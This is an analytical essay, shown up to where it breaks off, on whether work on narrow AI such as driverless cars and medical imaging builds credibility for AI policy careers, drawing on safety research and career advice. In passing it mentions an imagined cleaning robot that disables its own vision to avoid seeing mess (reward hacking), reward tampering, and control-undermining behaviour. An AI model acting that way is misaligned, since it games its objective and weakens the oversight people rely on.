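# Narrow AI Applications as AI Safety Issues, and Whether Work on Them Builds Credibility for AI Policy

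## Narrow AI applications and how they came to count as safety issues

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one kind of task, such as steering a car or reading medical scans. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about how much such systems matter. Many think the gravest risks will come from far more capable and general machines. Some of them have argued that a narrow application is still a sensible place to start, because a recognised expert on driverless cars may later be taken seriously on more powerful AI. Others doubt that this credibility lasts, or that knowing about cars helps much with anything else. The dispute depends on a few terms that writers in this field use loosely.

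The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, describes narrow AI as "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has learned from broad data and has many uses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A general-purpose model need not be AGI, and the interim report warns against confusing the two.

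The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. Driverless cars are usually classed as narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, covers only general-purpose AI and gives self-driving cars as its example of a narrow system that is out of scope. Leaving them out doesn't imply that evidence from self-driving cars is irrelevant. The 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report also focused on general-purpose AI, but it used evidence about narrow systems on the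 ground that they are "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

### Five applications and what goes wrong with them

The plainest failure came on 18 March 2018, when a driverless Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) adds that Uber's managers could review their operators' behaviour but rarely did, a detail missing from early press coverage, and that the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". This is a safety problem in the ordinary sense because a machine being tested on a public street killed someone who had no part in the test.

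Recommender systems choose which films, posts or products a user sees. Netflix held a public contest, the Netflix Prize, to make its own system more accurate, and subscribers brought a class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, over the exposure of private viewing records. Raji and Dobbe treat the case as a safety failure, even though nobody died, because the pursuit of accuracy harmed people whose interests the accuracy score did not measure.

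The harm they describe from face recognition, software that matches an image of a face to a person, begins before anyone uses the system. Developers need millions of faces to train and test it, and international standards class face images as sensitive biometric information. By the same reasoning as in the Netflix case, this counts as a safety problem because the people in the training data lose privacy and the developer has little reason to take that loss into account.

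Medical image reading means software that looks for signs of disease in scans. The medical failure Raji and Dobbe describe involved a related product that gave treatment advice, but an image reader could fail in the same way. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool built on IBM's Watson. Because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, the tool worked from official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to help in the clinic, and the programme closed without any physician trusting the tool enough to use it on a patient. The safety problem is that a system can look competent on a substitute for real patient data and then lead to worse care for sick people.

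Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision at each step. The standard worry is that a drone programmed to kill terrorists could also kill civilians. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes this type of failure but names no incident. This failure involves lethal force, but it belongs with the others because the machine does what its designers asked and also something they would have forbidden.

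Raji and Dobbe review the car crashes, Netflix and Watson, and conclude that investigators rarely trace such failures to a technical malfunction alone. Inattentive operators, absent managers and badly chosen data cause much of the harm. Their short workshop paper cannot show how common this pattern is, because it covers only a handful of cases, chosen because they fitted the categories under discussion. It does suggest that the knowledge of domain experts, whose reputations rest on one application, may be largely about companies, hospitals and drivers, and only partly about algorithms.

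### Two senses of "AI safety"

Whether any of these five belongs to "AI safety" depends on who is using the phrase. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two conceptions of the field. Under what it calls the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Studies of bias in face recognition and of how a superintelligent machine might escape control both qualify. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes that future, highly capable systems might cause, so the study of face recognition is marginal to the field or outside it.

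They claim that many researchers today would endorse the wide definition if asked, but work with the narrow one. For example, they cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also quote mission statements and research papers to the same effect. Their evidence is a selection of quotations rather than a count, and some of it depends on interpretation. When the researcher Richard Ngo writes of "AGI safety", they take him to mean the whole field of AI safety, but he could as easily mean one branch of it.

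Most of their paper argues for the wide definition. They ask which definition best explains why the accepted research programmes belong together, and which would reduce harm most if people acted on it. The second test matters more here because they think the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and whose advice gets into political discussions. A definition that leaves out bias, privacy and misinformation therefore also leaves out the people who know about them. If they are right, the same driverless-car engineer counts as an AI safety expert under the wide definition but only as a car-safety expert under the narrow one. But two research programmes can both aim to reduce harm from AI without sharing any methods, so even someone who accepts the wide definition has to ask separately whether lessons from cars hold for AGI.

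*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is a review of what safety researchers publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and kept 383 papers, or about one in seven.

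They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group, on noise and outliers, dealt with systems that fail when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a machine tampering with its own reward signal, and included the few papers on existential risk. Summarising the result for a policy audience in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the papers explicitly addressed extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

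The 383 papers are good evidence that a large engineering literature exists under the heading of safety, but weaker evidence about proportions. The search term "robust" brings in many papers on classifiers and noisy data, while the databases omit the online forums and much of the company research where people concerned about catastrophe tend to publish, a limitation the review acknowledges. The search also closed on 1 November 2023. The review excluded papers that contributed only to one application and offered no broader insight, so the 383 are not a sample of work on driverless cars or medical devices. They show that researchers working on present-day systems produce general methods, not that every narrow application is part of AI safety.

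Official documents have meanwhile shifted towards frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the 2025 edition of their report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. They say they narrowed the scope to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, that address the broader concerns.

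### How the near-term and long-term camps formed

The two senses of safety roughly match an older division between people who work on the near-term problems of AI already in use and people who work on the long-term problems they expect from much more capable AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two groups presentists and futurists and traces both to the field's first decades. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines with human-level thinking fairly soon. When those predictions failed, the field went through a lean period called the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked. Some avoided talking about human-level machines because they feared losing respectability.

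Deep learning and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reopened the question in the 2010s. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, produced rapid gains in tasks such as medical diagnosis and driving. Those gains made near-term applications urgent and distant projections more believable. Well-known figures in technology took up Bostrom's warnings, and researchers on current systems pushed back. Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft called such worry a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. Baum bases his account of the two camps on reading, observation and conversation, not a survey, and he allows that some experts belonged to both.

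Baum's own view, already stated in the 2016 article, was that people could often work on both sets of problems at once. For example, a drone that kills civilians and a superintelligent stock-trading system that physically attacks people both do damage while pursuing some other goal, and researchers did not know how to prevent that in general. He also complained that computer scientists had weaker links to government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, partly because private salaries kept them away. In the 2018 paper, he added that policymakers welcome researchers who bring them near-term issues, so it would often help to emphasise near-term AI. This is close to the argument for starting with a narrow application, though Baum was discussing which topics to raise, not how an individual builds a reputation.

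The most influential attempt at common technical ground came out in the same year as Baum's article. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

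- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so as to find no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to tell rubbish from lost property when it can ask people only now and then (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

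The first two arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right but takes too much effort to check often. In the last two, the robot has the right goal but learns badly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot, a narrow system, as its example, but Amodei and colleagues thought work on these problems would be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks, both short- and long-term". They based this on trends, chiefly towards greater autonomy and more complex environments, and did not test it. They also granted that engineers had handled many current problems with ad hoc fixes. Raji and Dobbe later matched three of the five problems to real events, linking the car crashes to safe exploration, Netflix to side effects and Watson to scalable oversight. Each match was partial, and in the Uber case the categories did not cover managers'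 failure to look at their own monitoring data.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to dividing AI issues into near-term and long-term. They collected definitions from earlier papers and found that the two terms mixed four different things: how advanced the AI system is (capabilities), how far in the future its effects on society fall (impacts), how well anyone understands the issue (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity). One author had defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by the state of the technology. Each of the four is a matter of degree, and an issue can be high on one and low on another. One of their examples is that data-hungry systems in use today may permanently change what people expect of privacy. People who sort issues into two categories are likely to overlook this one because it combines present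 capabilities with very distant impacts.

They concede that the four are not independent, since looking for the largest harms usually means accepting more speculation. Later developments still support the criticism. In 2016 a machine that undermines human control was a typical long-term issue, but by 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists control-undermining behaviour among the practical obstacles to safety testing. The potential harm is as extreme as before, but some of the behaviour now occurs. Face recognition and driverless cars have stayed near-term on every common definition, but that label does little to help a newcomer judge whether expertise in them is useful for anything larger.

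### The argument over narrow expertise

The credibility argument is that someone who solves a hard, visible problem with driverless cars gains a reputation, contacts and practice in dealing with regulators, and can use them when policymakers turn to more general systems. In a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Casper similarly argues that the field as a whole would benefit from work on cars, recommender systems and weapons, because it would produce reusable techniques and laws and win allies for people who worry about existential risk.

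The counter-argument is that people tend to stop calling a task AI once machines do it reliably (the AI effect), so an expert on driverless cars may come to be seen as an expert on cars rather than on AI. The expertise may also be about roads, sensors and drivers, and have little bearing on whether an AGI would be safe.

These positions run together three questions that can have different answers:

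- Do people still see the domain expert as an expert on AI?
- Does anyone with power consult that person about general systems?
- Is the advice right for those systems?

A government might consult a car-safety engineer because she knows how to run an accident investigation, whether or not it considers her an AI expert. She might also keep her standing as an AI expert and serve on committees while giving advice that is sound for cars but wrong for a general-purpose model.

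## The argument that expertise in one domain leads to influence over AI policy

Much of the support for the credibility argument comes from career advice. In June 2017, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The guide advised people worried about advanced AI on how to find useful work. It made the familiar distinction between near-term issues, such as liability for driverless-car crashes, and long-term ones. Brundage thought the long-term issues mattered more and rated short-term research "less likely to be highly impactful", since it had already received more attention. But he thought that for many people, short-term research would be a necessary or useful step towards the skills and credibility that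 the more pressing questions required.

He gave two other reasons to start with existing problems. Some policy tools might work for both weak and powerful systems, and people working on an existing problem can be more confident that it is real and that their work helps. However, he estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems. That made long-term work more neglected, and in his view an extra person could add more there.

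The 10% figure is an estimate for 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* reports that interest in regulating AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that catastrophic risk became a more prominent topic. 80,000 Hours now warns that Brundage's guide is probably out of date. In 2017 few institutions hired people for long-term work, so working on driverless cars or drones first was sometimes the only way into the field. That reason for starting with narrow applications weakens as jobs in long-term work become easier to find.

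The short-term jobs Brundage listed were mostly policy jobs, at think tanks, legislatures and agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which handles drones. A lawyer who drafts liability rules for driverless cars learns how agencies make rules and can apply that knowledge to another technology. An engineer who makes the cars safer learns about sensors and traffic, but still has to learn how policy is made. Brundage called a technical background in AI a rare asset in policy, but said it had to be combined with policy expertise. His guide therefore supports the credibility argument better for the lawyer than for the engineer.

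Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown made a more urgent case in *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risks. Moës represented a think tank, The Future Society, in Brussels, and Brown handled the institute's relations with the US government. Moës focused on who would have access to policymakers. Officials already dealt daily with advisers on fairness, privacy and similar issues, and those advisers were gaining experience. When more general systems arrived, a newcomer could not simply "claim authority" over people who had spent 10, 15 or even 20 years regulating the field. People who arrived early but talked only about AGI would also struggle, because policymakers would find them irrelevant and stop inviting them.

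The two men had other reasons besides credibility. Few people in government cared about AGI safety, and few resources went into changing that, so one more person could make a large difference. The skills would be useful on other issues if AI turned out to matter less. Early laws would also constrain later ones. Moës expected legislators to copy passages from old AI laws into new ones, so a safety requirement written today might last 10 or 15 years even if its sponsors lost all their influence.

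Moës and Brown were talking about AI policy as a whole, and one of Brown's remarks counts against specialising in a single application. He said governments were first trying to work out a common approach to AI across all sectors, and would then build sector-specific rules on top of it. If he was right, a driverless-car specialist in a transport ministry would have been badly placed to influence the general law while colleagues elsewhere wrote it.

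All this advice rests mainly on the testimony of insiders. A later 80,000 Hours article, for example, urged a significant number of people to build expertise in US AI policy and was based on conversations with senior officials, federal employees and congressional staffers. These people know how government works, but they are also the ones who got in. An adviser who worked on drones for ten years and never heard from a minister is unlikely to have been interviewed.

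### Four things an expert might carry over

A driverless-car expert who moves into general AI policy could bring credentials, contacts, practice, or a position that becomes important in a crisis. An expert may have some of these without the others. For example, a respected professor may know nobody in government.

Credentials help because officials often cannot judge technical advice, so they look for signs of competence such as a doctorate, a senior post or a record of solved problems. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who are recognised as competent in a subject and broadly agree on the causes of its problems and how to fix them. Governments tend to consult such networks when they are unsure what to do about a technical problem. The car expert already belongs to one, but whether that leads officials to listen to her about general-purpose models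 depends on whether they think of cars and models as one subject.

A credential adds the most influence where nobody else has one. Moës knew of one former programmer among the 705 members of the European Parliament, and guessed that this member would have a lot more influence if he worked on the AI file. Programming is a loose qualification for AI policy, but it stands out among people who have never written code, though less so once the parliament can call on specialists in the systems it wants to regulate. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, advised people not to rely on formal credentials alone, and emphasized writing well, knowing the jargon and experimenting with the technology firsthand.

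Even experts with excellent credentials can lack influence if officials decide that a question isn't technical. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, and virologists know more about it than anyone. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the research's defenders were sidelined once the US president dealt with it by executive order. The article draws on interviews with both sides and concludes that specialists were never going to settle among themselves how to govern this research. AI policy contains many similar questions, such as how much risk the public should accept.

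Contacts also help people gain influence. Brundage advised people to use their connections, partly because much of the thinking in AI policy was unpublished and partly because jobs opened at short notice. Moës described Brussels in 2020 as a place where everybody already knew each other and bargained among themselves, without listening much to outsiders. Someone who has spent five years in such a circle has an advantage that an outsider can't match by writing a good memo.

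Contacts are tied to particular offices. A car expert mostly knows people in transport departments, while decisions on general AI may fall to a security council or a science committee. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, raised a similar worry with Brundage, that someone could rise steadily in politics and still end up on a congressional committee that has no say. Brundage answered that people should be opportunistic. If their committee loses its relevance to AI, they should consider moving to one that has more, where their political capital may still be useful. This is reasonable, but it helps people with general political experience more than people known mainly for their work on driverless cars.

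*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to jobs in American government and think tanks, advises people early in their careers against specialising narrowly in AI if doing so keeps them from building networks and gaining tacit knowledge. On that view, work on a narrow application adds little by itself, and a newcomer might do as well in a job unrelated to AI if it puts her among the right people.

Practice means learning to do policy work by doing it. Brundage thought that much of the relevant knowledge, such as which policy levers to use and which proposals have no political chance, existed only in the heads of people working on the issues. An influential theory in political science, that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, helps explain why such knowledge is valuable. A legislator has little time and few staff, so a lobbyist who supplies research, draft clauses and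 the names of good witnesses lets her do more of what she already wanted to do. An expert who has learned to write useful briefs for busy staff by working on driverless cars could also write them on general-purpose models, if she knows enough about those models. But this kind of help makes sympathetic legislators more effective without converting the others, so it achieves little where few are sympathetic. In Brussels in 2020, for example, Moës said it was not yet politically feasible to raise AGI, although he had found a couple of policymakers who would have liked to discuss it.

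Some people have taken the idea of practice further and suggested that campaigners rehearse on an easier ban. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, an online comment, mentions vague talk of getting the world to ban gain-of-function research as preparation for banning dangerous AI. Campaigners might learn what works, or at least hit the obstacles early and learn what doesn't. Mistakes would also do less damage. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could antagonise the industry, or give one political party a reputation as the anti-AI party and push its rival to the other side, but mistakes in a campaign about viruses probably wouldn't affect AI politics. Others have proposed autonomous weapons as the rehearsal.

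The comment lists considerations, not a tested plan. Its writer recalled that leading biosecurity people were not very focused on such a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress, and noted that well-informed people disagreed about how any of this works. The United States suspended federal funding for some of this research but lifted the suspension after about three years, so even the practice case is hard. The credibility argument also tends to merge campaigning experience with domain expertise, which are separate in this case. A campaign against gain-of-function research would teach campaigners to build coalitions, but the domain experts were the virologists, many of whom were on the losing side.

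Being in place when a crisis comes may be the most important of the four. Policy usually changes slowly, but sometimes a policy window opens, when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood allows action, all at the same time. Brown thought that governments typically turn to an issue no more than once every five or even ten years, so someone with a brilliant idea two years after the law has passed may wait a long time. The economist Milton Friedman argued that large reforms happen when a crisis makes governments take up ideas that others have been developing for years. A common example is the influence of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, on Margaret Thatcher's policies.

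Applied to AI, the argument is that within a few decades, systems less generally intelligent than people could lead to mass unemployment, large security breaches or new kinds of weapons. Governments would panic and look for advisers, and the obvious choices would be people who had spent years working out what to do. Brundage made a modest version of this point to Wiblin, saying that governments should have some AI experts on staff who can deal with crises as they arise.

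If driverless cars caused the crisis, a car expert would be the natural person to call. In other crises her advantage is less clear, and the British example offers little support for it. The Institute of Economic Affairs had worked on economics before an economic crisis, so the equivalent for AI would be an institute that had worked on powerful general systems all along. *The US AI policy landscape* treats policy windows as unpredictable. That is a reason to have people in many different places, but it also means that each person has a fairly small chance of being in the right one.

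### Objections and replies

Some people who take AI risk very seriously doubt that policy is a good place to work. Their reasoning starts from heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, with the richest people having millions of times more than the median. If the good that small groups can do is distributed like wealth, people should look for strategies that usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously. On this view, a career in government offers few such chances and teaches cautious habits that make people worse at spotting them.

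One reply is that governments were behind many of the largest successes of the past half-century, including the eradication of smallpox and the early development of the internet. A single law can also be an extreme case. Another reply is that commercial success is a poor measure of impact. If Newton had not invented calculus, Leibniz still would have, and if Facebook had failed, another social network would probably have taken its place.

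The second reply also weakens the case of the side that makes it, because if somebody else would have founded the social network, somebody else would also have advised the minister. A policy adviser makes a difference only if her replacement would have given worse advice. Moës and Brown's answer was that very few people in government shared their concern about AGI, so a replacement would probably not have raised it. That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now. It also gives little support to someone whose role is confined to driverless cars, where many competent people want the same thing she does.

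Part of this disagreement is about what makes AI dangerous. Someone who thinks researchers will probably find a technical way to control advanced AI, but that companies may not use it carefully, has good reason to want influence over governments. Someone who expects no technical solution to arrive in time, but thinks people would adopt one if it did, has more reason to do technical research. These two people could agree about how ministers choose advisers and still give a newcomer opposite advice.

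Time is a more direct problem for the domain route. Brundage said that long-term work was probably more important, "especially if progress in developing AI systems occurs quickly", and he expected that implementing long-term policies would not become critical for years. Someone who followed his advice in June 2017 and went to work on driverless cars had about five and a half years before ChatGPT changed the politics of AI. That is long enough to make contacts and learn how an agency works, but not to match the 10 to 20 years of experience Moës described. He thought a couple of years was "way too short" to build a network, understand the issues and influence them.

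Defenders of the route can answer that people advance quickly in young fields. Brundage pointed to the small pool of talent and told Wiblin that newcomers to AI policy did not have to wait behind people with decades of experience. But a newcomer who can advance that quickly has little need to spend years working on cars first. The route makes most sense in a crowded field where newcomers wait a long time to advance, but it also takes longest there. By 2020 Moës already thought the main players in Brussels were in position and a newcomer was unlikely to disturb them, though Brown thought matters were less settled.

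A subtler objection is that working in a domain may change what the expert wants. Someone who takes a job in driverless-car safety as a stepping stone acquires colleagues, an employer and a reputation to protect, and after eight years general AI may look like a distraction from her work. Brundage seems to have had something like this in mind when he advised people to treat jobs in local government and small companies mainly as a way of gaining experience, though that advice is hard to follow for a decade.

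People who enter policy together can keep one another to their original purpose, which advocates of policy careers have offered as a safeguard. It suits a research group with a common aim much better than domain specialists, who scatter across hospitals, car companies and transport agencies. A change of aim is not always a loss. An engineer who sees the harm bad software does on public roads may conclude, on good evidence, that she should spend the rest of her career on car safety. Her work would be valuable in itself, but it would no longer be a route to influence over anything else.

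### A worked example with invented numbers

Invented numbers can make the competing claims easier to compare. Suppose a newcomer has a 0.5 chance of becoming a recognised expert on driverless cars. If she succeeds, there is a 0.2 chance that a government consults her on general AI, and if it does, a 0.5 chance that her advice is sound. Her chance of giving a government sound advice on general AI is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

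Alternatively, she could study general AI policy from the start. Without an established reputation, she has only a 0.1 chance of being consulted, but she knows the subject, so the chance that her advice is sound is 0.8. Her chance of being consulted and giving sound advice is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%, which is slightly higher than by the indirect route.

Which route ranks higher depends heavily on the 0.2. If governments are twice as willing to consult car experts on general AI, the figure becomes 0.4 and the domain route yields 10%, more than the direct route. The two routes are equal at 0.32. Nobody knows the true value that precisely, so two sensible people could recommend opposite careers because they disagree slightly about how open governments are.

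| Route (invented figures) | Consulted on general AI | Gives sound advice | Gives unsound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Domain | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Domain, governments twice as willing to consult | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Domain, plus serious study of general AI | 10% | 8% | 2% |

Bad advice from a trusted expert can do harm. Brundage gave the example of someone who stresses the strategic advantages of machine intelligence, says too little about cooperation, and so makes an arms race more likely. If unsound advice does as much damage as sound advice does good, the domain route has no net value on these figures, as the last column shows. Doubling governments' willingness to consult the expert would double both the harm and the benefit, so they would still cancel out. The direct route still has a positive balance of six percentage points.

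The bottom row shows an improvement that takes less effort than becoming famous. If the car expert also studies general systems seriously enough to raise the soundness of her advice from 0.5 to 0.8, she matches the direct route even if governments behave no differently. Brundage similarly suggested that people in short-term policy could build connections with those working on long-term concerns. However, studying general systems takes time away from cars and might lower her chance of becoming a recognised expert.

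None of these figures accounts for delay. If recognition takes eight years and governments make the main decisions within three, the domain route yields nothing, however good the expert's advice. If the timing is less certain and the direct route is open immediately, even the favourable 10% case matches the direct route only if there is at least an 80% chance that governments make the decisions after she is recognised. She might get another chance when governments revise their laws. Brown estimates five to ten years between rounds, so that chance would come eight to thirteen years after she started, and she would be amending rules that other people had written.

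## The record of solved problems ceasing to be called AI

Work on narrow applications builds credibility for AI policy best if officials still regard a driverless-car expert, for example, as someone who knows about AI. Computer scientists have complained for more than fifty years that people stop calling a task AI once a machine does it well. They have mostly repeated the complaint as a joke or a quotation, and the histories of particular fields only partly support it.

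### The sayings

The best-known version of this observation is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Writers credit it to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) traces that credit back only to October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman repeated the line in their books, all relying on a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*. McCarthy may well have said it, but O'Toole found no record from his lifetime.

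The idea is much older. O'Toole lists fifteen versions of it. The earliest, from 1971, is a remark that Donald Michie attributed to his fellow AI researcher Bertram Raphael, that AI is a collective name for problems that people can't yet solve properly by computer. Nine date from 1982 to 1985, during a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. O'Toole chose the entries to show how the wording changed, so we can't use their dates to judge how common the complaint was in any given year. He warns that the attitude "may be obsolete".

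Most versions of this observation are about the label "AI", but two are about thinking or intelligence. In 1979 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever a computer learned to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". The same year Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler felt that Hofstadter had misquoted him, according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*. The other version in circulation begins with "intelligence" instead of "AI". Only the versions about the label threaten a would-be policy adviser's credibility, because someone can deny that a chess program thinks and still regard its designer as an AI expert.

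Accounts also differ on why a program stops being called AI. In some, it loses the label when it works or becomes useful, and in others when people understand how it works. The difference mattered little for older software, because programmers had written the rules themselves. But a modern neural network can be useful for years while nobody can fully explain its decisions, so by the second standard it would still be AI.

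McCorduck later explained this as an "odd paradox". Successful programs were absorbed into whatever field used them and became "silent partners" to other methods, so AI researchers kept only the problems they had failed to solve. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, similarly said that useful discoveries soon grew into specialties with their own names, and outsiders then asked why AI had made so little progress.

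People in business said much the same. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, drew on more than twenty interviews with people involved. Participants told her that they would no longer even call a successful program artificial intelligence. But Phillips had picked an industry with many failures and wanted to explain them. She blamed inexperienced academic founders, products that didn't fit customers' existing computers, and publicity that promised too much. Most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s, and some companies sold the same techniques as knowledge management. A firm with a working product therefore had a commercial reason to drop the term, whatever the public thought about solved problems.

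### Computer algebra

Computer algebra is software that manipulates mathematical symbols as well as numbers. It can factor x² − 5x + 6 into (x − 2)(x − 3), or integrate x cos x to get x sin x + cos x, plus a constant. Researchers in the 1960s understandably considered this a problem for AI, since a student integrating by hand often has to guess which technique will work.

MIT's system, MACSYMA, grew out of three earlier projects. Carl Engelman presented the program MATHLAB in 1965, and two doctoral students, William Martin and Joel Moses, finished theses in 1967 on software for handling mathematical expressions and for integration. The combined system had about 60,000 words of code by 1971. Mathematicians, physicists and engineers around the United States used it over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and by the mid-1970s a consortium of users was paying for it. The consortium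 included NASA, the Department of Energy, the US Navy and Schlumberger, an oil exploration company.

According to O'Toole, researchers made such good progress on these problems that the subject left AI and became part of algorithm design and analysis. This is the clearest case of the AI effect because success seems to have caused the change. Indexers still filed Moses's *Macsyma* (2012), a history of MACSYMA in the *Journal of Symbolic Computation*, under both symbolic computation and software systems for AI, though they may only have been describing what the system was in the 1970s.

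Moses ran the project from 1971 to 1981, then became head of MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, dean of engineering and finally provost. In his memoir, *My Life* (2007), he still describes part of his research as belonging to the "knowledge based approach to Artificial Intelligence". His career did not obviously suffer from his subject's move out of AI.

That is one exceptional career, and he held the posts at a university, where colleagues could directly judge his work and his skill as an administrator. His success doesn't show that any government asked him about AI in general. The agencies in the consortium wanted help with mathematics, so a computer algebra specialist who got to know them would have made contacts in energy, space and the navy.

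### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess, the most commonly cited example, fits the sayings less well than people suppose. In 1950, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess, and early AI textbooks gave the game a prominent place. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

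*Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) describes what is publicly known of Deep Blue's method. The program uses minimax, which means it looks several moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose its best move. It can't follow most games to the end, so it stops at some depth and uses a formula to score the positions it has reached. Alpha-beta pruning saves it from examining moves that can't affect the choice. For example, suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3. If it then finds that the opponent can hold a second move to a score of 1, it can drop that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because the move is worth at most 1.

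Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's scoring system drew on grandmaster Joel Benjamin's knowledge, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. AI researchers had developed both the scoring formulas and alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s, and Korf thought that if any technique deserved to be called AI, this one did.

On its website for the Deep Blue matches, IBM answered "no" to a frequently asked question about whether the program used artificial intelligence. Korf noticed that IBM seemed to take AI to mean the simulation of human thought, and Deep Blue didn't play like a person. He also noticed that IBM credited expert systems for the program's opening moves, though these came from a stored table and not from a set of rules. He concluded that the company found "expert systems" a more respectable term than "AI".

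Korf was writing before the rematch had been decided, so IBM had rejected the AI label before its machine beat the champion. This fits poorly with the usual story, in which a problem loses the label after it is solved. Korf attributed the rejection to broken promises that had tainted the term. From about 1960, researchers had kept predicting that a computer would defeat the world champion within ten years. He also thought the name sounded boastful and that other computer scientists believed AI research lacked rigour.

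McCarthy was unimpressed by Deep Blue for a different reason. According to Vardi, he was disappointed that its success came from computing power rather than a deep understanding of the game. He said the fixation on winning tournaments had come "at scientific cost". He was judging what the work had taught researchers, and had not redefined AI in response to the machine's win. Wikipedia reports that he did not consider Deep Blue a good example of the AI effect.

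Chess programs are still called AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article by a linguist who thinks the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, includes programs that choose good chess moves among the things the term is used for. The Computer History Museum likewise presents chess and Go as important to the field's history. IBM's denial is good evidence of AI's reputation in 1997, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a problem is solved.

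### From a lost label to lost influence

McCorduck, Minsky and Korf were concerned about the reputation of AI research, and none of them was writing about who advises ministers. Applying the AI effect to the credibility argument is therefore an inference, and it needs several things to happen in turn:

1. An application becomes reliable enough for ordinary use.
2. Its specialists set up their own conferences and journals and stop describing themselves as AI researchers.
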